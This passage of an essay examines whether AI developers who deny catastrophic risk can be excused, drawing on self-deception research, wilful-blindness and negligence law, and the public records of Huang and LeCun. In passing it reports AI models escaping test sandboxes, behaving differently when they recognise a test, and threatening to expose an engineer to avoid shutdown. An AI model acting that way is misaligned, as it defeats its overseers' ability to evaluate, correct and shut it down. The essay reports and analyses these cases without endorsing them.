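On Mele's account, she really is mistaken, so her excuse depends on whether she could have controlled her bias. Mele thinks people can recognise and resist many biases, particularly about matters they consider important. Annette Barnes thinks we can criticise self-deceivers for lacking courage when they could have shown it without extreme difficulty or sacrifice. Neil Levy objects that self-deceivers of this kind rarely have this control, because they don't know when their wishes are distorting their judgement or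 which beliefs are affected.

Levy's objection is weaker for a founder than for an anxious mother like Allison. The founder probably doesn't let even an honest purchasing manager award contracts to his own brother, because she knows that interests distort judgement. She can therefore take precautions against her own bias without ever noticing it. The philosopher Elizabeth Linehan, like Guerrero, thinks people must scrutinise their beliefs more carefully when acting on them could do more harm.

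Mele later responded to critics by adding further conditions, one of which is that the person consciously thinks there is a significant chance that her belief is false. A developer who met this condition would believe that no catastrophe was coming while consciously thinking there was a significant chance of one. She would be aware of the risk, much as developer D is, and could be reckless. But Mele offers his conditions only as sufficient for self-deception, so a person could deceive herself without this awareness.

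### Global-Tech and wilful blindness

The US Supreme Court defined wilful blindness in a patent case, *Global-Tech Appliances v SEB* (2011, reproduced on FindLaw). The French company SEB had patented a deep fryer whose outside stays cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought one in Hong Kong, where it carried no US patent markings, and copied everything except its cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any patents, but didn't tell him it had copied SEB's. He didn't find SEB's patent, and Pentalpha began selling the fryers to an American company. When SEB sued, Pentalpha said it hadn't known about the patent.

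The Court ruled against Pentalpha by eight votes to one. It held that a defendant is wilfully blind if he believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The justices could see only one reason for Pentalpha's president to withhold information from the lawyer, which was so that he could deny everything later. A lower court had ruled that deliberate indifference to a known risk was enough, but the justices said that this test was too broad. They wanted the test to cover only people who "can almost be said to have actually known the critical facts".

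Developer C, who dropped her doubts during a funding round, may well meet neither part of the test. If she put the chance of a catastrophe at 5 per cent when she dropped the matter, she didn't think a catastrophe was highly probable, although 5 per cent would be more than enough for recklessness. She also may have done nothing to avoid the truth except stop looking for it, which is closer to the indifference the justices found insufficient. By the time of the release, she no longer suspected anything.

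It would be easier to show that a developer was wilfully blind to a particular fact than to the danger as a whole. Suppose C had heard that her agents had probably escaped their sandbox during a test, and told the testers not to send her the report. She would have thought a specific fact highly probable and acted to avoid confirming it. A company would be acting much like Pentalpha if it hired outside evaluators but hid from them that its model behaved differently when it recognised a test.

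Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, suggests that courts may find wilful blindness more often as AI makes company records easier to search. If a quick search would have ended a firm's ignorance, avoiding it would be a deliberate choice. This could apply to an AI company that could search its test logs in minutes. Under *Global-Tech*, however, a court would still have to find that someone at the company strongly suspected what the search would show.

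In dissent, Justice Anthony Kennedy pointed out that someone can think a fact highly probable and still conclude that it isn't so. He also questioned whether wilful blindness is always as bad as knowledge, and suggested that a person's reasons for staying blind might matter. A defence lawyer may have a respectable reason for not finding out whether his client is lying, whereas C's reason was that she wanted to close a funding round.

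### What experiments have found

People with a stake in the answer to a question often get it wrong without lying. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments in which pairs of people negotiated over a real Texas lawsuit. A motorcyclist sought $100,000 from the driver of a car that had hit him. One person in each pair played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and both read the same 27 pages of material. Before negotiating, they guessed how much the judge had awarded, with a small bonus for accuracy, and said what settlement would be fair. On average, those playing the motorcyclist guessed $14,527 more than those playing the driver, and thought a fair settlement was $17,709 higher.

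The bias seems to affect how people read the evidence. Among pairs who learned their roles before reading it, 28 per cent failed to settle, compared with 6 per cent of those who learned their roles afterwards. A founder is like the first group, because she usually has her shares before she reads the latest research on whether her product is dangerous.

Other experiments test whether people avoid information about harm to others. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), Dana, Weber and Kuang let people choose between $6 for themselves with $1 for a stranger, and $5 for each of them. About 74 per cent chose the equal split. In another version, people again chose between $6 and $5 for themselves, but didn't know which choice would give the stranger $5 and which would give him $1. The two possibilities were equally likely, and people could find out for free by clicking a button. Some 44 per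 cent didn't click. Where the payoffs were in fact the same as in the first version, only 38 per cent chose the equal split. The groups were small, with 19 people choosing in the first version and 32 in the second.

*Ignorance by Choice*, a 2023 meta-analysis by Vu and colleagues of 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people, found that 40 per cent of people avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid this information than when experimenters gave it to them. But people who chose to learn the facts were 7 percentage points more likely to act altruistically than people who received them automatically, so some of those who stayed ignorant were probably less generous to begin with rather than looking for an excuse.

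Few of these people would count as wilfully blind under *Global-Tech*. A 50 per cent chance isn't clearly a high probability, and they avoided the facts only by not pressing a button. C is like them in this respect, which suggests that the legal doctrine leaves out much of what people ordinarily mean by "not wanting to know".

People can also talk themselves into a belief. In *Self-Persuasion* (2022), Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele studied debaters at international competitions who were randomly assigned to argue for or against a motion. The debaters' factual beliefs moved towards the side they had to defend, and they became more confident in that side. An hour of exchanging arguments with the other side didn't remove the effect, and neither did a tenfold increase in the reward for accuracy. The effects were smaller than in laboratory studies, but the debaters had no financial stake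 in whether the motion was right. A chief executive who tells investors every week that her product is safe does have a financial stake, and she argues the same side for years.

### From ten dollars to founders' equity

In the lawsuit experiments, every $10,000 in the case was worth $1 in real money, so the participants were arguing over about $10. A founder with a billion dollars at stake would not necessarily be far more biased, because people may think harder when more depends on the answer.

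Babcock and Loewenstein describe a study in which teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania each listed the districts they considered comparable to their own. Average teachers' pay was $711 higher in the unions' lists than in the boards'. This is some evidence that experienced negotiators with real salaries at stake were biased too, though not hugely.

How much evidence people need before they believe something can depend on how a mistake would affect them. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Josh loves a particular chocolate and would hate to learn that exploited farmers produce it. He needs far more evidence to believe that they do than to believe that they don't. If he worked for a fair-trade organisation and would lose credibility by being wrong, he would take evidence of exploitation more seriously.

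A founder may lose little by wrongly dismissing the danger, even though an AI catastrophe could kill her and her family. She would bear only a tiny part of the total harm but keep all the gain from her shares. She may also expect a rival to build the same thing if she doesn't, in which case recognising the danger might cost her a fortune without making her any safer.

The experiments make it likely that equity pushes founders towards disbelief, but they can't show how strongly, because no one can randomly give people a billion dollars of stock and then measure their beliefs about extinction. They also can't show that equity changed any particular founder's mind.

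### Bengio on his own inattention

Bengio writes in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that he gave little thought to harmful uses of AI for most of his research career, which began in 1986. He then read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which argues that people could lose control of superhuman AI. He says that he understood the argument intellectually but hadn't digested what it meant for his own career, and that he carried on "somehow looking the other way".

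He had thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, but in the months after ChatGPT's release he came to expect it within 5 to 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence. He found this change painful because most people want to think their work does good. He thinks it is human nature to brush aside thoughts that it might not, or to take comfort in reassuring arguments.

Bengio's testimony is valuable because few people admit to motivated reasoning, and he had little to gain by admitting it. But he wrote it after changing his mind, and people who have abandoned a belief tend to remember their old reasons as worse than they were. He also had arguments at the time, since AI systems were still incompetent compared with people and many of his colleagues thought the danger remote. He may have made an honest error that he now describes too harshly, and even he may not be able to tell how much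 motivated reasoning contributed to it.

He names his career, his identity and his wish to see himself as good as motives, but not money. So a developer who owns no shares can still have a strong motive for disbelief. Someone who gave all her equity to charity would still have to admit, if she came to believe in the risk, that she had spent 20 years on something terrible.

### Accusations of self-interest on both sides

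Jensen Huang thinks the people who warn of catastrophe are the ones with suspect motives. He told CBS that since they are also building the technology, "they must be doing it for ulterior reasons", though he added that he didn't know what those reasons were. Hong reports that Huang suggested they are really asking for relief from existing laws, such as those on product liability and unauthorised entry into computers. Huang considers such laws sufficient for AI.

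A company might support a new licensing system if a licence protected it from lawsuits, but none of the remarks Hong reports includes such a proposal. Amodei has called for independent safety evaluators and international cooperation, and neither would by itself release Anthropic from liability. Public warnings are also a risky way to seek legal protection, since prosecutors could use them as evidence.

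Yann LeCun's complaint is partly ideological. He told Forlini that many people in AI safety "have an agenda to push", meaning effective altruism, a philosophical movement concerned with the risks of AI. Perfil's *Yann LeCun, un padrino que no tiene miedo* gives a more commercial version, in which panic leads Congress to pass laws that suffocate small start-ups and open-source software. Large companies can usually afford to comply with such laws, so they may gain from them.

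The Perfil column also points out that Amodei is about to take his company public. A reputation for building something dangerously powerful might attract investors. But LeCun calls the warnings "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", and if he is right, they are a poor way to attract investors before a share sale. According to Perfil, he also called Amodei both honest and crazy. So LeCun seems to think that Amodei is sincerely wrong, and Amodei might say the same about him.

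Both accusers have commercial interests of their own. LeCun's company competes with Anthropic. Huang's company, Nvidia, is worth $5.3 trillion because of demand for AI chips. When CBS News asked Huang why Americans should trust him on safety, he answered that Nvidia's success depends on AI being deployed safely and that the company's value would fall if it weren't.

That is a good answer for ordinary accidents, which can damage a company's reputation. It is much less convincing for a catastrophe, because shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. A 1 per cent chance of losing Nvidia's entire market value of $5.3 trillion is an expected loss of $53 billion. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the same 1 per cent means 80 million expected deaths, so protecting its market value gives Nvidia a reason to spend only about $660 to prevent each death. Huang may care about those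 people for other reasons.

Fear can also bias people. Someone worried about her house burning down may convince herself that she left the stove on, because believing it makes her go back and check. Researchers who worry about AI may come to believe in a danger that isn't there, and their salaries and friendships may then depend on that belief. If they persuaded governments to delay a safe medical technology for a year and people died as a result, they would also need an excuse.

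### Why a motive calls for outside checks

None of these motives shows that a belief is false. A homeowner who wants to sell his house may be right when he says the roof is sound. But a sensible buyer sends her own surveyor, because the seller would probably have said the same about a bad roof.

The same reasoning applies to a developer's assurances. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a system is dangerous. She also thinks a founder with a large stake would call it safe 95 per cent of the time if it were safe, and 80 per cent of the time if it were dangerous. By Bayes' rule, the founder's assurance lowers her estimate only from 10 to about 8.6 per cent. If an independent expert would call the system safe 90 per cent of the time if it were safe, but only 20 per cent of the time if it were dangerous, his assurance would lower her estimate from 10 to about 2.4 per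 cent. The founder's assurance is still slight evidence of safety, so it would be a mistake to treat the founder's stake as proof of danger.

The founder should also allow for the possibility that her financial interest has biased her reasoning. The chance of a flaw in B's safety argument led to about 8 million expected deaths on the earlier figures. If owning a tenth of the company made a flaw twice as likely, the figure would rise to about 16 million. B can't tell by introspection whether his shares have had this effect, since biased reasoning usually feels like ordinary reasoning. He therefore has a stronger duty than a disinterested researcher to let other people check his argument.

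Disclosing the interest isn't enough. Babcock and Loewenstein's participants were no less biased after merely reading about self-serving bias, though they did expect their opponents to be biased. *Creating Convergence*, by Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, reports better results from a more demanding exercise, in which participants read about the bias and then listed the weaknesses in their own case. Only 4 per cent of pairs who did this failed to settle, compared with 35 per cent of those who didn't. A founder could do the exercise in an afternoon, but she might leave out the weaknesses she found too uncomfortable to think about.

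She therefore needs outside reviewers too. They must be financially independent of her and have full access to the system and its test results. Without that access, they will be no more use than Pentalpha's lawyer. An evaluator who hopes the company will hire him again isn't fully independent, so the company shouldn't be free to replace him whenever he finds something worrying.

Experts with no stake may be hard to find, since many people who understand these systems own shares in AI companies or work for organisations that exist to warn about them. The founder could appoint reviewers with conflicting interests, including some who would gain from finding a fault, and test his view against their criticism. If B did this and his critics found nothing that should have changed his mind, his shares would only slightly weaken his excuse. If he refused a review he could easily have afforded, he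 couldn't complain when survivors assumed that the shares had influenced him.

### Evidence that interest sustained a belief

Even if people with shares in AI companies are more confident that AI is safe than people without them, the shares may not be the cause. People who feared AI may never have founded an AI company, or may have left before their shares were worth anything. In that case, their beliefs would explain their lack of shares. Some profitable beliefs also make AI seem more dangerous. For example, a company that expects its systems to become extremely powerful can use that prediction to attract investors.

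Following one person over time is more informative. If her estimate of the danger fell when she received her shares, although she had seen no new evidence, her financial interest is the obvious explanation. That explanation would be stronger if her worries returned soon after she sold the shares. Investigators would have to rule out other explanations, such as persuasion by new colleagues with good arguments.

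She may also have demanded more proof of alarming results than of reassuring ones. Suppose her company repeated a safety test three times whenever the result was alarming but accepted every reassuring result immediately. This would make the system look safer than it was, even if nobody intended it. Investigators could find the pattern in the test records without guessing what anyone was thinking.

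Another sign is that the belief survives the loss of every argument for it. In 2023, a developer might have said there was no danger because language models couldn't plan. When they began to plan, she might have said they couldn't act outside a test. When agents attacked Hugging Face, she might have said better sandboxes would solve the problem. Each argument may have been reasonable when she made it, and people sometimes find better reasons for what they already believe. But if her confidence never fell, even briefly, it probably didn't depend on those arguments.

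A developer's past conduct can also count in her favour. If she had previously delayed a profitable release because a test worried her, she would have shown that evidence could change her mind even when it cost her money. Bengio's change of mind similarly suggests that his earlier disbelief was open to evidence, since he gave it up within months of seeing what ChatGPT could do, although this meant doubting the value of his life's work.

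## How to tell whether professed disbelief is sincere

Outsiders usually have only a developer's word for what she believes. If she feared a catastrophe while telling everyone there was no danger, she did not sincerely disbelieve in the risk, so disbelief cannot excuse her. Courts and survivors would therefore want better evidence of her beliefs than her denials of the danger.

### Why public statements prove little

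An executive can easily say that AI won't kill anyone, and her investors will be glad to hear it. Denying the risk may also help her in court, because recklessness usually requires awareness of the risk. So an executive who privately put the risk at 5 per cent would have much the same reasons to deny it as one who put it at zero.

Companies can also benefit from public alarm, but profiting from a warning doesn't show that someone disbelieves it. According to Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang told a Goldman Sachs conference on 10 September that there was so much talk about cybersecurity because the industry was about to launch products. "And what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked. Business Today's *‘Dario is wrong, knows absolutely nothing...’* quotes a leaked memo, attributed to OpenAI's chief revenue officer, that described Anthropic's message as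 "built on fear".

### Five kinds of evidence

A developer who has said the same thing to many audiences for years is more likely to mean it, especially if some of those audiences wanted to hear something else. If she tells investors her system will soon outthink everyone and tells legislators it is only a fancy autocomplete, at least one of those claims is probably insincere. But a developer can consistently repeat something she doesn't believe, and an honest one may change her mind when the evidence changes.

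A developer's disbelief is more likely to be sincere if she held it before she could profit from it. A professor who dismissed the danger in 2010 and founded an AI company in 2020 didn't adopt her view to protect the company. She may have kept it for that reason, though, and in 2010 she was thinking about much weaker systems.

Private papers and testimony are often franker than interviews. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) mentions emails, revealed in lawsuits after the 2008 financial crash, in which people who worked on mortgage securities called those securities garbage. Few of these emails came from top executives, and a trader could think a particular bundle of loans was garbage without expecting house prices to fall across the country. Likewise, an engineer who writes that "our sandbox is a joke" may not expect AI to kill anyone. Testimony can also be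 biased, since a former colleague may have a grudge or work for a competitor.

A personal sacrifice or risk is better evidence of sincerity if it makes sense only for someone who holds the professed belief. OceanGate's founder could have stayed ashore, but he rode in his own submersible and died in it, so it is hard to accuse him of only pretending to think it was safe. An AI developer would also be among the victims of a global catastrophe, but she would be exposed to that risk even if she stopped developing AI, so her exposure is weak evidence of what she believes.

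A developer who professes disbelief could promise to pay $1 billion to victims' families if her system killed more than a million people by 2035. Her expected cost would be zero if she thinks there is no chance of this happening, but $1 million if she thinks the chance is 1 in 1,000. The test is imperfect, because a sincere disbeliever might refuse if her lawyers feared disputes over what the system had caused, and an insincere one might sign because she expected to be dead or bankrupt before anyone could collect.

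A sincere person can often say what would change her mind, and she reconsiders if it happens. Someone who only wants to calm the public has a reason to avoid a specific answer. But plenty of sincere people are dogmatic, and an insincere one can name evidence that would come too late to matter, such as an AI system killing a million people.

### What bankers did with their own houses

After the 2008 crash, many people thought Wall Street had expected it and sold bad mortgage securities anyway. Cheng and colleagues tested this by looking at how people in the business bought and sold their own homes. A banker might praise mortgage securities to earn a bonus, but she has no such reason to buy a house she expects to lose value.

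The study sampled 400 people who worked in mortgage securitisation, which means bundling home loans into securities for investors. Most were vice presidents or managing directors, and all had registered for an industry conference in 2006. One comparison group was 400 analysts who studied large companies other than housebuilders. They worked for similar firms and also earned more during the boom, but they had no special knowledge of housing. The other group was 400 lawyers who didn't specialise in property, matched to the securitisers by age and location. Public records showed which homes each person had bought and sold between 2000 and 2010.

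If the securitisers had expected a crash, they should have sold homes before 2007, or at least avoided buying more. But they showed little sign of selling more than the analysts or lawyers in 2004–2006, and they bought more. In 2005, they made about 12 purchases of second or more expensive homes per 100 homeowners, compared with 7 among the analysts and 8 among the lawyers. After adjustments for age and for already owning several homes, only the difference from the analysts was statistically significant.

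The people who sold mortgage securities also did worse with their own homes than the people who invested in those securities. The sellers' returns were about 6 percentage points lower than if they had simply kept the homes they owned in 2000. One would expect the opposite if the sellers had known a crash was coming and the buyers hadn't.

Bonuses might explain some of the purchases, since a banker who expects a crash may still spend a bonus on a bigger house. But the securitisers didn't buy more cautiously relative to their incomes, and in 2007–2009 they were quicker than the other groups to sell homes they had bought during the boom. They seem to have expected their high incomes to last.

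Most of these insiders probably shared the error that ruined their customers. The study doesn't show why they made it, and their bonuses may have biased them. It covers middle managers, not the heads of banks, and it would have missed anyone who bet against housing in some other way. A few people may have known the truth without noticeably changing the averages.

Investigators could look for similar evidence about AI developers, but few private decisions depend on the risk of extinction as directly as buying a house depends on house prices. A developer who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent will probably keep paying into her pension, because she still thinks there is a 95 per cent chance she will need it. Her share dealings wouldn't help much either. Cheng and colleagues preferred evidence from homes to evidence from employers' shares because loyalty can affect what people do with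 shares. The risk of extinction also gives her little reason to sell, since she couldn't spend the proceeds afterwards.

### Jensen Huang

Huang co-founded Nvidia in 1993, so he had an interest in selling chips long before reporters began asking him whether AI would end the world. He has no earlier, disinterested opinion on modern AI to compare with his current one.

Jensen Huang has been fairly consistent in publicly dismissing an AI doomsday. In December 2025, he told Joe Rogan that it would not happen (TweakTown, *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang tells Joe Rogan an 'AI doomsday is never…'*). Ma reported in May 2026 that Huang had accused some chief executives of having a "God complex" about the apocalypse (*Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a 'God complex'*). In July, he called the end of humanity "complete nonsense" in an interview with Axios (*Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist*, 2026).

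*Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026) contrasts Huang's September estimate with his advice a few weeks earlier that AI companies should pace themselves if they felt out of control. The August remark is weak evidence that he privately took the risk seriously, because he had already called extinction nonsense in July, and someone can advise a worried company to slow down without expecting a catastrophe. By "zero" he may also have meant "extremely unlikely".

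Jensen Huang's conduct is consistent with both sincere and insincere disbelief. In October he said that people who think AI will end civilisation "really ought to stop working on it", according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang says AI cyber incidents should not be tolerated*. Yet Nvidia, which he runs, supplies companies whose leaders say the danger is real. If he thinks they are wrong, he has no reason to stop selling them chips, but he would have a commercial reason to continue even if he secretly agreed with them.

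The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO says he would cut off buyers who build unsafe AI* reports that he also said he would cut off a customer who was developing unsafe AI, after talking to them. He called the question hypothetical, so he gave up nothing by answering. Nvidia is also giving $250 million of computing time over five years to British research on AI safety. That is a lot for a university, but Nvidia takes in that much in less than six hours, based on the latest quarterly revenue of $96.2 billion given in Attack of the Fanboy's *What did Jensen Huang say about AI ending the world by 2030?* A company might make such a gift because it feared a catastrophe, because it wanted AI agents to be more reliable, or because it wanted good publicity.

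Huang's responses to contrary evidence also don't settle whether his disbelief is sincere. In a fictional test scenario, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal an engineer's secret to avoid being shut down. According to UNIAN's *"Терминатора" не будет*, Huang told Rogan that the model was probably copying fiction and that its behavior was no sign of self-awareness. He may be right on both points, but a system can be dangerous without being self-aware, and it can blackmail someone even if it learned to do so from fiction.

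Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026) reports Huang's answer to Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more. "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific," Huang said. Hinton replied that nobody can accurately calculate the risk from a technology that has never existed before. If so, that undermines Huang's estimate of zero as much as Hinton's of 10 per cent. Huang doesn't say in these remarks what would change his mind, though his interviewers may not have asked.

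Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, told Axios in September that Huang was "talking his own book" but was also "genuinely a techno-optimist". That is an outsider's opinion, but Huang's public record doesn't contradict it.

### Yann LeCun

LeCun has denied the risk since at least the 2023 post that Field cites, and he told Forlini much the same in 2026. In between, he left Meta after twelve years and founded AMI Labs. He kept his view when he changed employers, but he had a stake in AI at both companies. Statements from before he joined Meta would be better evidence of whether he is sincere, though few researchers worried about extinction then.

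He left a company that builds language models to found one that works on world models. This is some evidence that he means what he says about the limits of language models, though it is weakened by the fact that founders can become very rich. The move also doesn't show what he thinks about the dangers of his own world models.

De Agostini reports that LeCun worries more about large companies shaping regulation to keep out competitors than about extinction. Someone with that worry has a motive to play down the danger in public. But someone who sincerely thinks the danger is imaginary would naturally have the same worry.

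In April, LeCun dismissed the fuss over Mythos, a model Anthropic had reportedly held back because of cybersecurity concerns, as "BS from self-delusion". According to Business Today, he also told people to ask economists about AI's effect on jobs rather than listen to him, Amodei, Altman, Bengio or Hinton. So he doesn't claim authority on every question about AI, which counts slightly in his favour.

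His explanation of July's attack on Hugging Face fitted the view he already held, so he could easily have given it whether or not he was sincere. If a well-designed sandbox failed, his response would reveal more about his sincerity.

The evidence of sincerity is somewhat better for LeCun than for Huang, because LeCun has staked his career on a closely related technical claim. Neither man's public record shows that he is pretending.

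### What a company says and what its staff believe

A company's statement is poor evidence of what any particular person there believes. Lawyers and press officers may have written it, and the chief executive may have approved it without agreeing with every word. Private individuals can also speak too broadly. Coxon wrote about what "the people building AI" believe, but thousands of people build AI, and he can't have known what they all believed.

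The difference between an engineer's own beliefs and her employer's stated position matters for blame. An Anthropic engineer who had always thought the danger was imaginary could plead her own disbelief after a catastrophe, despite her employer's warnings, but she would have to explain why those warnings hadn't made her look into the matter more carefully. An engineer who privately feared a catastrophe while working at a company that denied the danger couldn't use the company's confidence as her excuse.

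### If the disbelief was a pretence

Suppose a developer says publicly that the risk is zero, but after a catastrophe investigators find messages in which she told her husband it was 5 per cent. Her excuse fails, and she is in the same position as developer D, except that her estimate was higher.

She also wronged people by deceiving them. Her staff might have resigned, and legislators might have required more tests, if they had known what she thought. Taking those choices away would have been wrong even if the system had never hurt anyone. The lie would be less serious if she had said the risk was zero but believed it was one in a billion, since many people round such numbers down.

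The date of the messages matters too. If she believed her denials at the time of the release and began to doubt them a year later, she still has her excuse for the release. But she would be lying if she kept denying the danger, and she would be to blame for leaving the system running if she could have withdrawn it.

In a criminal trial, prosecutors would have to prove that a developer who professed disbelief privately believed there was a risk, and a strong suspicion wouldn't be enough. Survivors deciding whether to trust her again could reasonably ask for less proof.

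A developer can also pretend to be worried. Suppose he warns of catastrophe to make his product sound powerful, while privately thinking the idea is nonsense. If the catastrophe happened, he could truthfully say that he hadn't expected it, and a subjectivist would have to treat him like any other sincere disbeliever. He would still have deceived the public, and his warnings would make it very hard to convince a jury that he hadn't believed them.

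## How negligence is judged when the risk is disputed

Survivors who sue a developer for negligence don't have to prove what she believed. They have to show that she owed them a duty of care, that she breached it, that the breach caused their losses, and that the harm was foreseeable. Lawyers usually treat foreseeability as part of the other three, but in a case about AI it would probably be the main dispute.

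### Duty

Duty is probably the easiest element to prove. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) cites the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law. Under the *Restatement*, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm owes a duty of reasonable care. Because the duty depends on conduct, a developer can't escape it by saying she saw no risk.

Courts sometimes narrow the duty of care when a vast number of people could sue. A tenant who fell on a dark staircase during the New York blackout of 1977 sued the electricity company, whose gross negligence had caused the blackout. In *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), the state's highest court held that the company owed him no duty, partly to avoid exposing it to crushing liability to millions of people. A developer could cite that case, but it would be strange if developers owed people less care the more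 people they endangered.

### What a competent developer should have known

Courts ask what a competent person in the defendant's position should have foreseen, so a company can't protect itself by staying ignorant of its own products.

In 1951, the crew of the ship *Wagon Mound* spilled furnace oil into Sydney harbour. Sparks from welding set the oil alight, and the fire damaged a wharf. The Privy Council, then Australia's final court of appeal, held in 1961 that the ship's operators weren't liable to the wharf's owners for the fire, because they couldn't reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn on water. They could have foreseen that the oil would foul the wharf, but that was a different kind of harm. A developer who expected fraud and hacking but not mass death might hope for the same result.

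In the second *Wagon Mound* case, the owners of two ships damaged in the same fire as in the first case sued separately, with different evidence. This time, the Privy Council found that a competent ship's engineer would have seen a small risk of fire. It held that a reasonable person wouldn't ignore even a small risk if he could remove it without difficulty or expense.

A manufacturer has to know more than an ordinary person. The leading American case is the Fifth Circuit's *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973). Clarence Borel installed insulation from 1936 to 1969. He knew that asbestos dust was bad for him, but he and his workmates believed it dissolved in the lungs. He died of diseases caused by the dust before his case came to trial. The court upheld a verdict against six manufacturers, none of which had ever tested how their products affected the workers who used them.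 It held each manufacturer to "the knowledge and skill of an expert". An expert manufacturer must keep up with the science, test its products, and do more research the greater the possible danger. It may not simply wait for others to raise the alarm.

The manufacturers could point to a 1945 study of insulation workers in Navy shipyards, in which researchers found only three cases of asbestosis and called the work "relatively safe". But an expert would have noticed that 95 per cent of the men had done the work for less than ten years, when the disease usually takes ten to twenty-five years or more to appear. When other researchers examined 1,522 insulation workers in the 1960s, almost half had signs of the disease. A developer who relies on safety tests lasting a few weeks should likewise ask whether the danger would show up that quickly.

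The verdict rested on strict liability for failing to warn, but the Fifth Circuit said the foreseeability requirement matched the standard of care in negligence. The jury also found four of the six manufacturers negligent but none grossly negligent, so even a manufacturer that had never tested its product might avoid a charge requiring gross negligence.

*Borel* counts against developer A, who never considered the danger, because an expert would have considered it. Its implications for B, who studied the danger and rejected it, are less clear, because AI experts still disagree about catastrophe, whereas by the mid-1930s experts universally accepted that asbestos dust caused disease. *Borel* requires a developer to know about that disagreement and to test her system, but it doesn't establish which experts she should believe.

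In a 1991 asbestos case, the California Supreme Court held that a manufacturer is strictly liable for failing to warn of a risk only if it knew of the risk, or could have known of it from the generally recognised and prevailing best scientific knowledge. A developer would argue that a disputed theory isn't "prevailing". Survivors would reply that the prevailing view, even among many sceptics, is that the risk is above zero.

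Even a very small risk can create a duty to warn. The *Borel* court relied on an earlier case in which a company sold polio vaccine without disclosing that about one person in a million would catch polio from it. The judges in that case refused to treat the risk as negligible just because it was so small. But a warning lets a patient refuse a vaccine, and it wouldn't let anyone opt out of the risk that an AI system might kill everyone. So in most lawsuits over an AI catastrophe, the question would be whether the developer should have added controls or delayed the release.

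### The Learned Hand formula

In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Judge Learned Hand of the Second Circuit suggested a way to assess negligence. A barge called the *Anna C* had broken loose in New York harbour in January 1944 after a tug's crew adjusted its ropes. It drifted into a tanker, was punctured by the tanker's propeller, and sank with its cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak. The barge's attendant had been away for 21 hours and had made up a story to explain his absence.

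Hand said that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). A person who omits a precaution is liable if

$$B < P \times L$$

The probability was higher in a busy harbour in wartime, and it would have cost little to keep an attendant on board. The court held that the owner should have had someone there during working hours, unless the attendant had an excuse for being absent.

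Suppose a safety control costs $100 million and would prevent an AI catastrophe causing $100 billion of damage. The cost is 0.1 per cent of the loss, so the developer has a duty to adopt the control if the probability of catastrophe is above 0.1 per cent. If the control would remove only a tenth of the risk, the threshold rises to 1 per cent.

| Probability of catastrophe | Expected loss | Control removes all the risk | Control removes a tenth of the risk |
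|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 billion | Due | Borderline |
| 0.1% | $100 million | Borderline | Not due |
| 0.01% | $10 million | Not due | Not due |
| 1 in a million | $100,000 | Not due | Not due |

Both sides might agree on the cost of the control and the size of the loss but disagree about whether the control was required, because it is compulsory at D's probability of 1 per cent and a waste of money at B's original one in a million. The court would have to decide what probability a competent developer would have accepted on the evidence available at the time, and neither man's figure binds it.

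The larger the possible loss, the lower the probability needed to require a precaution. If a court valued each life at $10 million, $100 billion would represent only 10,000 deaths. Eight million deaths would represent $80 trillion, and a developer would then be negligent for omitting a $100 million control that removed the whole risk if the probability were above about one in 800,000. I doubt many judges would follow the arithmetic that far. Hand himself said only that the algebra would "possibly" make the idea clearer, and he used no numbers.

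### When the whole industry is careless

A developer may say that she took the same precautions as everyone else. Whitney's *The T.J. Hooper* reproduces part of a 1932 opinion in which Hand rejected this kind of defence. Two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York in March 1928, and the barges sank in a gale. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews missed a forecast that would have led them to take shelter. Most tug owners didn't supply radios, though reliable ones were cheap. Hand accepted that ordinary practice is usually reasonable, but he wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must ultimately decide what precautions are required.

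If every AI company tested its agents in insecure sandboxes, none could use the others' carelessness as a defence. Hand added that since some owners had thought radios necessary, the rest had been "too slack". Survivors could similarly use one company's precautions as evidence against another that had dismissed the danger, although the argument would be weaker if those precautions were expensive. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary standards, such as the US government's AI Risk Management Framework, can already carry legal weight because American courts ask what is reasonable, not just what is common.

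### Rival experts in court

Each side would bring its own experts to argue about the probability. *An Epistemologist in the Bramble-Bush*, an essay on scientific evidence, reports that Hand objected to this practice early in his career. He thought it absurd to ask jurors to choose between experts who were there only because the jurors lacked their knowledge.

American federal judges screen expert evidence before a jury hears it. Since *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), they have considered whether other people can test an expert's method, how often it goes wrong and whether other scientists accept it. Under *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), they can also exclude an opinion if the gap between the data and the conclusion is too big. They might exclude an expert's personal estimate that the chance of extinction is 10 per cent, or that it is zero. They would more readily admit evidence about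 how often AI agents had escaped from sandboxes, or what the company's own tests had found.

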